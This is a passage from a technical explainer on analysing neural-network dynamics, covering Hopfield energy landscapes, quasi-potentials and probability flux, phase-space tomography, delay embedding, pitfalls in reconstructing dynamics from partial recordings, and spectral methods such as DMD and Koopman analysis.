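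Unwanted minima appear well below this limit. With 30 units and five patterns, about 85% of random starting states led to a stored pattern or its reversal. Another 5% led to states very close to a stored pattern, and 10% to stable states with no obvious meaning. One common kind of spurious minimum is a mixture, in which each unit takes the majority value of three stored patterns. In a large network with few patterns, such a mixture is about three quarters as deep as a stored pattern, so the two can be told apart by their energy. A pattern and its reversal can't, because they have the same energy.

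Dense associative memories, which Krotov and Hopfield proposed in 2016, hold many more patterns because their energy rewards a close match more steeply:

$$E = -\sum_\mu F(\xi^\mu \cdot s).$$

Hopfield's original energy corresponds to $F(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2$, apart from a constant. In a network of 100 units, a stored pattern has an overlap $\xi^\mu \cdot s$ of 100 with itself and typically about 10 with another random pattern. Squaring the overlaps makes the pattern's own term 100 times larger than a typical competing term, and raising them to the fourth power makes it 10,000 times larger. With $F(x) = x^n$ the capacity grows in proportion to $N^{n-1}$, and with an exponential $F$ it grows exponentially in $N$. But when $F$ grows faster than $x^2$, three or more units must interact at once, which a matrix of pairwise weights can't represent.

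### Two units that never settle

Now take two units with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first unit copies the second, and the second takes the opposite of the first. Starting at (1, 1), the state moves to (1, −1), (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and back to (1, 1). In each state, only one unit would change if updated, so the order of updates affects the speed but not the direction. Because the network cycles through all four of its possible states, a function that never rises along the cycle must have the same value at each. Hopfield's formula gives zero for all four because the two weights cancel.

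The same reasoning applies to any network that cycles, including the one Sussillo and Barak trained to produce sine waves. *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics of Associative Memory Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) notes that symmetric weights rule out limit cycles and chaos. Most trained recurrent networks are asymmetric, since nothing in ordinary training keeps $W_{ij}$ equal to $W_{ji}$.

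A network with asymmetric weights is not guaranteed to have an energy function, but it may still settle. Hopfield ran 30-unit networks with random asymmetric weights. They usually reached a stable state, but occasionally entered a simple cycle or wandered chaotically within a small region of state space.

An asymmetric network can have an energy function of a different form. If the two units above have graded values and run in continuous time, they follow $\dot{x} = -x + \tanh y$ and $\dot{y} = -y - \tanh x$. Their state spirals in to zero, and $\ln\cosh x + \ln\cosh y$ decreases throughout. *Minimax and Hamiltonian Dynamics of Excitatory-Inhibitory Networks* (Seung, Richardson and colleagues, 1997) constructs a Lyapunov function for networks with symmetric connections within the excitatory and inhibitory populations and antisymmetric connections between them. This function guarantees stability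 only under certain conditions, and if these fail, the network may have stable limit cycles. So symmetry is sufficient for an energy function but not necessary. However, there is no general method for writing down an energy function for an arbitrary trained network.

### What noise adds

Without noise, the height of an energy barrier has no fixed meaning. If $E$ never rises as the network runs, neither does $E^3$. Cubing the energies in the four-unit example turns −6, 0 and 2 into −216, 0 and 8. The valleys stay in the same places, but the barrier between them grows from 8 to 224.

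The amount of noise determines how much energy differences affect where the network spends its time. In the usual noisy version of Hopfield's network, units sometimes move against their inputs, and the long-run probability of a state is proportional to $e^{-E/T}$, where the temperature $T$ sets the amount of noise. At $T = 1$ the four-unit network spends about 99% of its time in the pattern or its reversal, and at $T = 4$ only about 44%. The time to cross an energy barrier grows roughly exponentially with the barrier's height divided by $T$. The review *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* describes a model of a single population of neurons in which switching becomes exponentially rarer as the population grows. A large population can therefore hold a memory for a long time even though noise would eventually erase it.

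The link between probability and energy also works in reverse, and this provides a landscape for asymmetric networks. Suppose that a network follows $\dot{x} = F(x)$ plus noise of strength $\sigma$, equal in all directions, and that $P(x)$ is the long-run probability density of finding it at $x$. The *quasi-potential* is

$$U(x) = -\ln P(x),$$

so the states that the network visits most often lie lowest. If the network has an energy $V$ and simply moves down its slope, then $U$ equals $2V/\sigma^2$ plus a constant. In general, the slope of $U$ explains only part of the motion:

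$$F(x) = -\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\nabla U(x) + \frac{J(x)}{P(x)}.$$

Here $J$ is the flux, a steady flow of probability. In the long run probability can't accumulate anywhere, so the flux has to circulate.

The biophysicist Jin Wang and his collaborators developed this description for neural networks. Their paper *Nonequilibrium landscape theory of neural networks* (Yan, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) connects the flux to asymmetry in the weights. For an oscillating network, they found a landscape with a ring-shaped valley. The slope draws the state into the ring, and the flux drives it around.

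The quasi-potential $U$ can rise along a noiseless trajectory, so it is not strictly an energy function. *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* explains that in the limit of weak noise, the leading part of $U$ is a true Lyapunov function. In that limit, the flux is perpendicular to the gradient.

### What the landscape leaves out

A system with two variables shows how much information the flux can hold. Let

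$$\dot{x} = -x + \omega y, \qquad \dot{y} = -y - \omega x,$$

with independent noise of strength $\sigma$ added to each. For every value of $\omega$, the quasi-potential is the same round bowl, $(x^2 + y^2)/\sigma^2$ plus a constant. With $\omega = 0$ the state jitters around the bottom, and with $\omega = 10$ it circles the bottom about 1.6 times per unit of time. The landscape contains no trace of the rotation, its speed or its direction.

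Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026), in *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, used this freedom to build a memory for sequences. They designed landscapes with three, four and five wells and added a rotating force that leaves the long-run probabilities unchanged. They then trained a network of 128 units to reproduce each system. The state rests in one well at a time and visits them all in a preferred order. Without the rotation, the wells would have the same positions and depths but the order would be lost, so the landscape alone shows which memories are stored but not their sequence.

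The *entropy production rate* can at least indicate that the landscape leaves something out, because it is zero when the flux is zero and positive otherwise. For the rotating bowl, it is $2\omega^2$.

The energy of the symmetric part of a network's weights can be a poor guide to what the whole network does. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues trained networks on known systems, then split them, roughly, into symmetric and asymmetric parts. In a network trained on the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, the symmetric part alone drives the state away from the attractor, and the asymmetric part brings it back. In another chaotic example, the symmetric part has a single energy minimum, but the full network never settles there.

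Flux also changes how a network moves between memories. On a landscape without flux, the most likely route between two valleys crosses the lowest pass, called the saddle, and the return route is the same path in reverse. *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* reports that flux shifts the crossing point away from the saddle and separates the two routes. The height of the saddle then no longer determines how fast the network switches.

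The landscape is also hard to measure. *Quantifying the Landscape of Decision Making From Spiking Neural Networks* simulates thousands of neurons for a long time, reduces them to the average firing rates of four populations, and counts how often two of those rates fall into each cell of a grid. States that differ only in the other two populations fall into the same cell. The resulting map is least certain at the tops of barriers, because a point where $U$ is 10 above the valley floor gets only one visit for every 22,000 at the floor. *Energy Consumption Optimization, Response Time Differences and Indicators in Cortical Working Memory* (2024) studies a large brain network and avoids counting by solving approximate equations for the mean and covariance of the network's activity.

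### Oscillators trained through their energy

Some systems have an energy by design. Gemo, Bonnin and Corinto (2026), in *Leveraging phase model reduction and equilibrium propagation for neuromorphic design optimization*, simulated networks of weakly coupled electronic oscillators. If $\psi_i$ is the phase of oscillator $i$ relative to a common rhythm and the coupling weights $w_{ij}$ are symmetric, the phases move down the slope of

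$$E(\psi) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\cos(\psi_i - \psi_j).$$

When every phase is 0 or $\pi$, each cosine is 1 or −1, so the formula becomes Hopfield's energy. The formula describes only the phases, and it holds only if the coupling is too weak to disturb the oscillations themselves.

Gemo and colleagues trained the weights with *equilibrium propagation*, a method that Scellier and Bengio introduced in 2017. The network first settles freely, and the procedure records $\cos(\psi_i - \psi_j)$ for every pair. A weak force of strength $\beta$ then pulls the phases toward the desired answer, the network settles again, and each weight changes by

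$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,\frac{\cos(\psi_i^\beta - \psi_j^\beta) - \cos(\psi_i - \psi_j)}{\beta},$$

where $\psi^\beta$ are the phases under the pull and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the pull narrows the gap between two phases from 60° to 59°, the cosine rises from 0.500 to 0.515, so the weight increases and holds them closer together next time. The update lowers the energy of the corrected state relative to that of the free one. Each weight needs information only from the two oscillators it connects, which makes the method attractive for hardware.

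A network of 256 oscillators was trained to store ten drawings of digits, with one oscillator per pixel. It was then started from damaged drawings, for example with 10% of the pixels inverted. Accuracy reached 100% but fell again with further training. In one failed run, the state came close to the correct 6 and then drifted into a mixture with features of a 4 and a 1. Since the phases only move toward lower energy, the mixture must have had lower energy than the nearly correct 6, even though it was a worse answer.

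Ten patterns in 256 units is only 0.04 per unit, well below the limit of 0.138. But that limit may not hold here, because it applies to random patterns stored with Hopfield's rule, and some of these digits share many pixels. Gemo and colleagues trace the decline mainly to oscillators that settled near the boundary where the readout switches between black and white, so a small shift in the minimum could change the answer. Letting strong weights decay and limiting the total weight into each oscillator prevented the decline. With these changes, a network trained on real handwritten digits classified 88.4% of test images correctly. The training images were chosen because they were close to a typical example of each digit.

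### Transformers with an energy

An energy-based transformer takes a context and a candidate answer and outputs a single number, the energy of the pair. To make a prediction, it starts with a rough candidate and adjusts it by gradient descent to lower the energy. The energy landscape is therefore defined over possible answers, not over the network's internal states. Its minima are the answers that the model rates as fitting the context better than nearby alternatives. Training alone doesn't guarantee that the lowest minimum is correct or that gradient descent will reach it.

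Pasqualetti and Guo (2026), in *Attention by Synchronization in Coupled Oscillator Networks*, apply an energy inside the transformer instead. They replace the standard form of attention, the operation that determines how much each token draws on the others. Each token gets an oscillator whose state $z$ is a point on a sphere. Fixed anchor points $r_j$ pull on it with positive weights $w_j$ that depend on the input, and it moves down the slope of

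$$V(z) = -z^\top h, \qquad h = \sum_j w_j r_j.$$

Unless the pulls cancel exactly, $V$ has one minimum, at $h/|h|$, and one unstable point directly opposite. It has no spurious minima because the anchors are fixed and the moving oscillators don't influence each other. Pasqualetti and Guo prove that the oscillator reaches the minimum from every starting point except the unstable one. Its final distances from the anchors then give the attention weights.

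In software tests with two-dimensional oscillators, this attention beat standard attention by one percentage point at recognising spoken keywords. It was worse at predicting text in the WikiText-2 dataset, where its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 11.09 higher with two-dimensional oscillators and 2.98 higher with 32-dimensional ones.

The guarantee also means that the landscape's shape carries almost no information. For every input, the landscape has one valley and no barriers, and only the valley's position and steepness change. Explaining why one token draws on another requires knowing how the input set the weights $w_j$, which the network computes before the oscillators start to move.

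## What is phase-space tomography, and could it be used on a neural network?

Phase-space tomography reconstructs a distribution over phase space from several lower-dimensional projections. Accelerator physicists use it to study particle beams, but it has so far only been proposed for neural networks. It could be useful there because a network's long-run distribution gives its quasi-potential, and nobody can measure every variable of a brain at once.

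Each particle in a beam has a position and a momentum in each of three directions, so it is a point in a six-dimensional phase space, and the beam is a cloud of points. (For a network, one point is the state of the whole network, and the cloud is the set of states from many runs or many moments.) A detector records only a projection of the cloud. For example, a thin wire that sweeps across the beam gives off electrons in proportion to the number of particles that hit it. This gives the beam's density along one axis, but each reading combines particles with different momenta.

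### Two clouds that look the same from two sides

Let $u$ be a particle's position and $v$ its momentum, scaled so that each has variance 1 across the beam, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. Magnets can rotate this cloud in the plane of position and momentum. After a rotation by an angle $\theta$, a detector that measures position reads

$$s = u\cos\theta + v\sin\theta,$$

which has variance $1 + \rho\sin 2\theta$.

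The detector reads the position with no rotation and the momentum with a rotation of 90°. Both variances are 1 whatever the correlation, so these two views can't distinguish a cloud with $\rho = 0.9$ from one with $\rho = -0.9$. At 45°, the variance is 1.9 for the first cloud and 0.1 for the second.

These three views determine the cloud completely if it is Gaussian, but other shapes need more views. Hoover and Wong (2024), in *High-dimensional maximum-entropy phase space tomography using normalizing flows*, reconstructed a two-dimensional spiral using one to seven evenly spaced views, and the spiral's arms emerged quickly as they added views.

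### From profiles to a distribution

The simplest way to combine the views is back-projection, the idea behind medical CT scans. It spreads each measured profile back across the plane, along the direction the detector summed over, and adds the results. The sum is large where many profiles indicate particles, but the resulting image is blurred, so practical versions sharpen each profile first.

Back-projection needs many views from all around the cloud. With fewer views, many different distributions fit the data, and something else has to pick one. Maximum-entropy tomography starts with a prior guess $f_*$ and looks for the distribution $f$ that matches every profile and has the largest relative entropy,

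$$S = -\int f \ln\frac{f}{f_*}.$$

This is the distribution that departs least from the prior. It equals the prior multiplied by one function per view, and each function depends only on the coordinate measured in that view. The standard algorithm, MENT, starts with all these functions equal to 1. For each view, it computes the profile that the current guess would produce, then multiplies that view's function by the ratio of the measured profile to the computed one. It repeats this until the computed profiles match the measured ones.

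This method returns a round cloud with zero correlation when given only the views at 0° and 90° and a round Gaussian prior. That result is wrong for both clouds in the example, but the method doesn't add a correlation that the data don't support.

### Thirty-six profiles of a proton beam

Hoover (2024), in *Four-dimensional phase space tomography from one-dimensional measurements of a hadron beam*, applied the maximum-entropy method to a proton beam at the Spallation Neutron Source. He reconstructed the beam's distribution over two positions and two momenta, leaving out the direction of travel. Four scanners, each with a horizontal, a vertical and a diagonal wire, measured 12 profiles at once. The diagonal wires provide the 45° view, which shows how horizontal and vertical position are related. Repeating the measurement at three magnet settings gave 36 profiles.

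The reconstruction reproduced the measured profiles down to the noise level. But Hoover stresses that different distributions can produce the same projections. To see how tightly the measurements constrained the distribution, he simulated the same 36 measurements on four known distributions and compared each reconstruction with the original. The two-dimensional projections were mostly accurate. The exception was a beam with a hollow core, where the reconstruction matched the profiles but left particles in the core, because the algorithm flattens its Gaussian prior only as much as needed to fit the data.

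A hollow core is hard to see because of the number of dimensions. A thin spherical shell of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions has the one-dimensional profile

$$g(s) \propto (1 - s^2)^{(n-3)/2}.$$

In two dimensions the shell is a ring, and its profile is lowest in the middle and highest at the edges, so the hole is obvious. In three dimensions the profile is flat. In four dimensions it is highest in the middle, even though the shell is empty there.

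### Six dimensions

Hoover and Wong extended maximum entropy to all six dimensions, in simulation only. They used 25 and then 100 one-dimensional views in random directions. One test distribution was two concentric shells. The maximum-entropy method approximated its interior better than a plain neural network trained only to fit the views. The plain network left no particles in the core. With 100 views, its reconstruction was still wrong and split into two separate clumps.

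Hoover and Wong also cite a theorem that, for a broad class of distributions, almost every low-dimensional projection is nearly Gaussian when the full space has many more dimensions. Large differences between distributions then produce only small differences between profiles, which are easily lost in noise. They conclude that for some distributions, tomography may become practically impossible once the gap between the dimension of the space and that of the views is large enough. The gap was five in their own work, and would be 255 for one-dimensional views of a 256-unit network.

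Two-dimensional images carry more information per view. Roussel, Edelen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient 6-dimensional phase space reconstructions from experimental measurements using generative machine learning*, used a small neural network to generate a cloud of simulated particles. They sent the cloud through a simulation of the beamline and adjusted the network until the simulated images matched the real ones. The network here is a tool for describing the beam, not the object of study. They reconstructed an electron beam at the Argonne Wakefield Accelerator from 20 images, which took about 8 minutes to measure and another 17 to compute. An earlier direct measurement of a six-dimensional distribution had needed about 5 million readings over 32 hours.

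The reconstruction accurately predicted 16 further images, apart from minor discrepancies. Those images were taken at magnet strengths between those used for fitting, which is an easier test than predicting an entirely new kind of view. In simulations, the method had trouble with large regions of uniform density. It also doesn't estimate its own uncertainty, which Roussel and colleagues name as the most urgent problem to fix.

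### What a neural network would have to supply

All these reconstructions rely on a known transport map, the rule that carries particles from the point of interest to the detector. Hoover used a 4 × 4 matrix for each measurement. For a network in software, the transport map is its own update rule, which is known exactly. But beam transport can be run backward without losing information, while the contraction that makes attractors useful for computing discards information as the network settles, so the earlier distribution is hard to recover. In the one-unit memory, two states that start 0.1 apart near the same stable point are only about 0.00001 apart five steps later, and a slightly noisy measurement could barely distinguish them by then.

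The method also needs views that the experimenter can vary. In software, the experimenter can take any view, so there is no reason to use tomography. For example, one can calculate the correlation between two units directly from recordings of both.

The remaining problem is the number of dimensions. Roussel and colleagues note that a grid with 100 cells per dimension has $10^{12}$ cells in six dimensions. For 256 units, even two cells per dimension give about $10^{77}$, far more than any set of recordings could fill. The recordings also cover only the states reached from the chosen inputs and starting points, so they can miss whole attractors.

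Trained networks often use far fewer dimensions than they have units. *Data-driven reduced modeling of neural dynamics* models a 100-dimensional decision network with one variable, and uses two variables each for a 100-dimensional sine-wave generator and a 256-dimensional multitask network on a memory task. A distribution over two variables is easy to plot, but finding the right curved surface inside the larger space is a separate task. When the network runs in software, full recordings of its states are available for that task.

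Even a perfect reconstruction would give only the distribution, not the rule of motion. The rotating bowl, for example, has the same long-run distribution at every speed. Distributions at successive times would give more information while the system is settling, but not once the distribution is steady.

So tomography is of little use for software. It suits analogue hardware and brains better, because part of their state is hidden, but their transport map is usually unknown and the sensors are often fixed. The closest working methods use measurements over time instead of rotated views.

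### Using time in place of magnets

Suppose a state moves around a circle at a steady rate and a sensor records only its horizontal coordinate, $y = \cos\phi$. A reading of 0.5 is ambiguous because the state passes that value twice per cycle, once as $y$ rises and once as it falls. The reading from a quarter of a cycle earlier resolves the ambiguity because it equals $\cos(\phi - 90°) = \sin\phi$, which is the missing vertical coordinate. The system's own motion rotates the hidden coordinate into the one the sensor measures, much as the magnets do for a beam.

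*Delay embedding* generalizes this. It replaces the unknown state with a list of successive readings,

$$\big(y(t),\, y(t-1),\, \dots,\, y(t-k+1)\big).$$

In 1981 Floris Takens proved that if the phase space has $m$ dimensions, $2m + 1$ readings are generically enough to give every state its own list, with nearby states having nearby lists. Later work showed that the number of readings only has to be more than twice the dimension of the attractor, rather than of the whole phase space. A limit cycle is one-dimensional, so three readings are enough, even in a network of 256 units.

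The theorem requires a bounded phase space, a smooth and reversible update rule, and noise-free readings. The rule must also stay the same, so a system with changing input needs an extended version of the theorem that takes the input into account. "Generically" means that exceptions exist but are rare in a precise sense. If the delay in the circle example is half a cycle, the second reading is the first with its sign reversed, and further readings at that spacing add nothing. Symmetry can also cause exceptions. The chaotic Lorenz system has two lobes that are mirror images in two of its three variables, so delayed readings of the third variable don't show which lobe the system is in.

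When the conditions hold, the reconstructed attractor is a smoothly distorted copy of the real one, so it preserves whether the dynamics are cyclic or chaotic. But the copy covers only the part of phase space that the recorded trajectory visited, and it does not show how the original variables influence one another.

### Learning the rule from recordings

*Dynamical-systems reconstruction* aims for the rule of motion itself. A common approach is to train a model with a hidden state $z$,

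$$z(t+1) = f(z(t), u(t)), \qquad y(t) = g(z(t)),$$

where $u$ is the input and $y$ the recorded activity. Training adjusts $f$ and $g$ until the model reproduces the recordings. Researchers then analyse $f$ in place of the real system, for example by searching it for fixed points.

This works only if a model that reproduces the recordings also has the right dynamics, and no recording of a real brain can confirm that. Several groups have therefore tested the approach on simulated systems whose dynamics they know.

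### A chain that looks like a line attractor

The test in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) used two networks that compute a running sum of their input in different ways. One was a line attractor, and the other was a feedforward chain, which passes a signal from one stage of activity to the next and holds it only while it travels through. No stage of the chain sustains its own activity, and every eigenvalue of the chain's weight matrix is zero.

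They recorded 5% of the neurons in each network and fitted a linear model with five hidden dimensions. Both fits were excellent, and both had a single slow direction, with a time constant more than 64 times the next longest. An earlier study had taken a ratio above 2 as the sign of an approximate line attractor. Both networks met that criterion, but only the first had such an attractor.

Qian and colleagues attribute the error to the model's small size. A long chain can have a long memory because it has many stages. A five-dimensional model has too few dimensions for that many stages, so it can produce a long memory only with a large eigenvalue.

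A small calculation with their formula for noise-driven linear networks makes this concrete. Let each neuron in a chain receive its own noise and, except for the first, an input of weight 1 from the neuron before it. Someone records only the last neuron and fits a model of one neuron with a connection of weight $a$ to itself. With unlimited data, the best-fitting weight is

$$a = \frac{\text{Cov}(z_{\text{last}},\, z_{\text{last}-1})}{\text{Var}(z_{\text{last}})}.$$

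| Neurons in the chain | Real self-connection | Fitted self-connection | Fitted time constant (in units of one neuron's own) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.97 | 36 |

The last neuron fluctuates slowly because noise from all the others accumulates in it. The model has no data on the other neurons, so it represents the slowness as feedback. More data would not help, because the values in the table are already calculated for an unlimited amount.

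The error can occur in non-normal networks, where activity can grow for a while without any slow mode. With 5% of the neurons recorded, the model fitted to one such network had a false line attractor, and the model fitted to another had a false plane attractor. Qian and colleagues prove that when the weights are symmetric, the fitted model never has a longer time constant than the real network, and that it recovers a good line attractor even from a small sample of neurons.

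Nonlinear networks gave worse errors. Their activity can't grow without limit, so a fitted model can have an unstable fixed point and still produce plausible output. Four methods fitted to recordings of 5% or 10% of the neurons each produced a limit cycle that the real network did not have. Adding hidden units to the model to represent the unrecorded neurons did not remove the problem. Delay embedding didn't appear to distinguish the line attractor from the chain either.

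### Testing models against known answers

Qian and colleagues chose their networks to expose a particular weakness. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2025) and the 2026 version of the project, *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, provide a broader set of tests. The Toolkit includes networks trained on five kinds of task, among them the three-bit memory, a set of 15 cognitive tasks and the control of a simulated arm. It simulates spikes from each network's units. Researchers can fit their models to these spikes and then compare each fitted model with the network that produced the spikes.

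One experiment fitted 35 models, with between 2 and 64 hidden dimensions, to the three-bit memory. The smallest models could not reproduce the firing rates, while the largest reproduced them well but had hidden activity with no counterpart in the real network. A comparison of how fast nearby trajectories separate or converge favoured the models with 8 to 16 dimensions.

Choosing the model that best reproduces the recordings can therefore mean choosing a more misleading one, as it clearly did in one task. The network for that task stored a stimulus by shifting the phase of an oscillation. Judging by the fitted models, it appeared to use different average firing rates instead. As the models grew, the share of variance in the true firing rates that they captured rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the share of their hidden activity that the true states could account for fell from 0.97 to 0.92.

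For real recordings, where the true states are unavailable, Versteeg and colleagues propose checking whether a model's hidden state can be recovered from the firing rates it predicts. Hidden activity that doesn't affect the predictions fails this check. On the three-bit memory, the check's results closely followed those from comparing the model's hidden states with the true ones. Versteeg and colleagues caution that the check can miss an invented feature that changes the predicted rates only slightly.

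Unknown inputs cause a further problem. Suppose a recorded unit stays at 0.9575. It may be resting in a stable state, or it may have no memory and be held there by a constant input. A model that infers the inputs along with the dynamics can fit the recording either way. On the three-bit memory, some models reproduced the network's activity almost perfectly but had none of the relevant fixed points, because the inferred inputs produced the activity instead. Only models that inferred the inputs accurately had the right fixed points, and the Toolkit cannot measure that accuracy without the true inputs.

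A similar gap appears in models of a single neuron. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) trained models on the current and voltage of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the classic description of how a neuron fires. The equations also contain hidden variables for the opening and closing of ion channels. The paper concludes that recovering these hidden states does not guarantee that a model has the right mechanism. Recordings with additional currents made the fitted models agree more closely with each other but did not show that they had recovered the dynamics.

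### What can narrow the choice

Information from outside the recordings can help. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) compared two models of a simulated zebrafish circuit. One model, which had no information about the wiring, largely missed the connections from one population of neurons to another and compensated with false feedback inside the second population. When the researchers pushed it to an extreme state and let it relax, it oscillated, unlike the simulated circuit. The other model was given information about which connections existed between the two populations, but not their strengths. It recovered the pattern of their signs and strengths and relaxed almost exactly as the simulated circuit did.

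Wiring diagrams are rare, so Qian and colleagues recommend disturbing the system directly. A push to the last neuron of a feedforward chain dies out within a few time constants. In a line attractor, the part of the push along the line persists. But if the line involves 1,000 neurons equally, a push to one of them leaves only a thousandth of its size in that neuron, which would be hard to detect above the noise. A push to all 1,000 neurons in the right pattern would persist in full. Qian and colleagues leave open how precisely an experimenter must target the push to tell the two circuits apart.

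## What do frequencies and spectra reveal about a network's computation?

Harmonic analysis describes a signal or a system as a sum of components with definite frequencies. It needs little data, since a single sensor can pick up a rhythm even when most of phase space is hidden. But researchers use the word "spectrum" for three different things, and a frequency has a different meaning in each:

| Spectrum | What it comes from | What a frequency means |
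|---|---|---|
| Power spectrum | A recording of activity over time | How often the activity repeats per step |
| Eigenvalues | The Jacobian, or a linear model fitted to recordings | How far a deviation rotates per step |
| Fourier components over inputs | The responses to all possible inputs | How often the response repeats as the input number increases |

In a feedforward network that adds two numbers, the activity of the units may rise and fall many times as one of the numbers goes from 0 to 100, even though it does not oscillate over time.

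### What a power spectrum discards

For a recording $x(0), \dots, x(T-1)$, the power at frequency $f$ (in cycles per step) is

$$P(f) = \frac{1}{T}\left|\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} x(t)\,e^{-2\pi i f t}\right|^2.$$

The one-bit memory rests at 0.9575 or −0.9575, so all its power is at frequency zero. The version with the reversed weight alternates between the two values, so all its power is at half a cycle per step. Since these networks can give identical outputs, the difference between their spectra reflects only how they store the bit. The stored value can't be read from either spectrum, because reversing a signal's sign leaves its power unchanged.

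Squaring removes the phase of each component, which determines where its peaks fall in time. For example, the sequences $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ have equal power at all four of their frequencies, although the first is a single pulse and the second is active throughout. *Phase randomisation* creates a new signal with the same power spectrum as the original. It keeps the sizes of the original's Fourier components, gives them random phases and transforms the result back. Researchers use the new signal as a control. If an analysis gives the same result on both signals, that result depends only on the power spectrum.

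A spectrum of a long recording also mixes everything that happened during it, which can obscure transient structure, as Furman, Minati and Duch (2026) warn in *A Dynamical Microscope for Multivariate Oscillatory Signals*. They simulated 30 oscillators whose wiring switched every 10 seconds between four patterns. The four resulting regimes occupied overlapping regions of phase space, but the state moved at different speeds in each, and the regime accounted for about half the variance in speed.

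### A rhythm with a lifetime

Eigenvalues give both a frequency and a rate of decay. Suppose that the Jacobian at a fixed point has the pair

$$\lambda = 0.95\,e^{\pm 2\pi i/20}.$$

In suitable coordinates, each step turns a deviation by 18° and shrinks it to 95% of its length. After 20 steps, the deviation points in its original direction again, with 36% of its original length. Its half-life is $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.95 \approx 13.5$ steps. Any linear measurement of the deviation follows $C \cdot 0.95^t\cos(18°t + \varphi)$, where $C$ and $\varphi$ depend on the measurement and the starting state. A negative real eigenvalue such as −0.95 corresponds to a turn of 180°, so the deviation reverses direction at every step.

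If noise keeps disturbing this network, its power spectrum has a broad peak near one cycle per 20 steps. Noise would also give a limit cycle with the same period a broad peak there. So the peak alone can't show whether the network has a limit cycle or a stable fixed point that it keeps spiraling back toward.

### Estimating eigenvalues from recordings

*Dynamic mode decomposition* (DMD) estimates eigenvalues when the update rule is unknown. Schmid and Sesterhenn developed it for the study of fluid flows. Apart from an initial rescaling of the data, Colbrook, Drmač and Horning (2025), in *An Introductory Guide to Koopman Learning*, give these steps:

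1. Put the recorded states into the columns of a matrix $X$, and the states one step later into the columns of $Y$.
2. Factor $X \approx U\Sigma V^*$ with a singular value decomposition, keeping only the $k$ largest singular values. The columns of $U$ are the main directions in the data.
3. Compute the $k \times k$ matrix $A = U^*YV\Sigma^{-1}$, which is the least-squares linear rule for one step, restricted to those directions.
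4. Find the eigenvalues $\lambda$ and eigenvectors $b$ of $A$. Each $\lambda$ gives a frequency and a rate of growth or decay, and the vector $Ub$, called a *mode*, gives the pattern across units.
5. For each mode, compute the residual $|YV\Sigma^{-1}b - \lambda Ub|$. A large residual means that the fitted rule does not simply multiply this pattern by $\lambda$.

Suppose that a sensor records $y(t) = 0.95^t\cos(18°t)$. With one reading per column, $A$ is a single real number and can't represent a 20-step rhythm. With two successive readings per column, as in delay embedding, DMD finds the exact rule

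$$y(t+1) = 1.807\,y(t) - 0.9025\,y(t-1),$$

and its eigenvalues are the original pair.

### Making a nonlinear system linear

DMD is exact only if the recorded quantities evolve linearly, which the activity of a neural network rarely does. In 1931 Bernard Koopman showed that a nonlinear system becomes linear if one follows measurements of the state instead of the state itself. The *Koopman operator* $\mathcal{K}$ turns a measurement $g$ into the value that $g$ will have one step later:

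$$[\mathcal{K}g](x) = g(F(x)).$$

This operator is linear even when $F$ is not, because advancing the sum of two measurements gives the same result as advancing each and then adding the results. The drawback is that there are infinitely many possible measurements.

Sometimes a few are enough. Take the system

$$x(t+1) = 0.9\,x(t), \qquad y(t+1) = 0.5\,y(t) + x(t)^2.$$

The $x^2$ term makes the system nonlinear, but $x^2$ is multiplied by 0.81 at every step. The three measurements $x$, $y$ and $x^2$ therefore follow an exact linear rule with eigenvalues 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81. An *eigenfunction* is a measurement that is multiplied by the same factor at every step. For example, $y - 3.23x^2$ is an eigenfunction of this system because it halves at every step.

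In the one-bit memory, the sign of $x$ is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1, since the update never changes it. With the reversed weight, each update flips the sign, so the eigenvalue is −1. In both cases the eigenfunction is the stored bit, so Koopman analysis can in principle identify the variable a network computes with. The eigenvalue alone is much less informative, because a constant measurement also has eigenvalue 1.

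The sign function jumps at zero, where the two basins meet. No continuous function can stay constant along every trajectory and still take different values on the two basins, because it would have one value on each basin and those values would have to agree at the boundary. This limit applies to most fitted models, since they use continuous functions.

### Small linear models of nonlinear systems

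*Extended* DMD applies the algorithm to a chosen list of functions of the state, called a dictionary. The list often needs to be long. Moore, Mann and Chen (2024), in *Automated Global Analysis of Experimental Dynamics through Low-Dimensional Linear Embeddings*, instead train a deep network to find a few suitable measurements. An encoder turns a series of delayed readings into a small set of variables, a linear rule advances them, and a decoder converts them back. Training compares predictions with recordings over a horizon that changes as training proceeds. The team chose the smallest number of variables that did not make predictions noticeably worse:

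| System | Original variables | Variables in the linear model | Earlier linear models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol circuit (a limit cycle) | 2 | 3 | 20 to 100 |
| Duffing oscillator (two wells) | 2 | 6 | 21 to 1,000 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neuron | 4 | 3 | not given |
| Lorenz-96 weather model, periodic regime | 40 | 14 | not given |

For the Van der Pol circuit, a two-variable model failed to capture the approach to the limit cycle, while a four-variable model showed signs of overfitting. The Duffing model correctly predicted that two trajectories that started close together would end in different wells. It must still be wrong somewhere near the boundary between the basins, because the argument about the sign function also shows that a finite linear model can't be exact if its variables are continuous and distinguish the two wells.

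Duke Pratt School of Engineering's *AI Learns to Build Simple Equations for Complex Systems* (2025) describes these models as easier to interpret because they are small. The team also built an energy function from modes that decay and used it to test stability. The linear rule is easy to read, but each variable is a complicated function of the readings, and someone still has to work out what it represents. None of the nine systems in the study was a trained network.

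### What data cannot reveal about the Koopman spectrum

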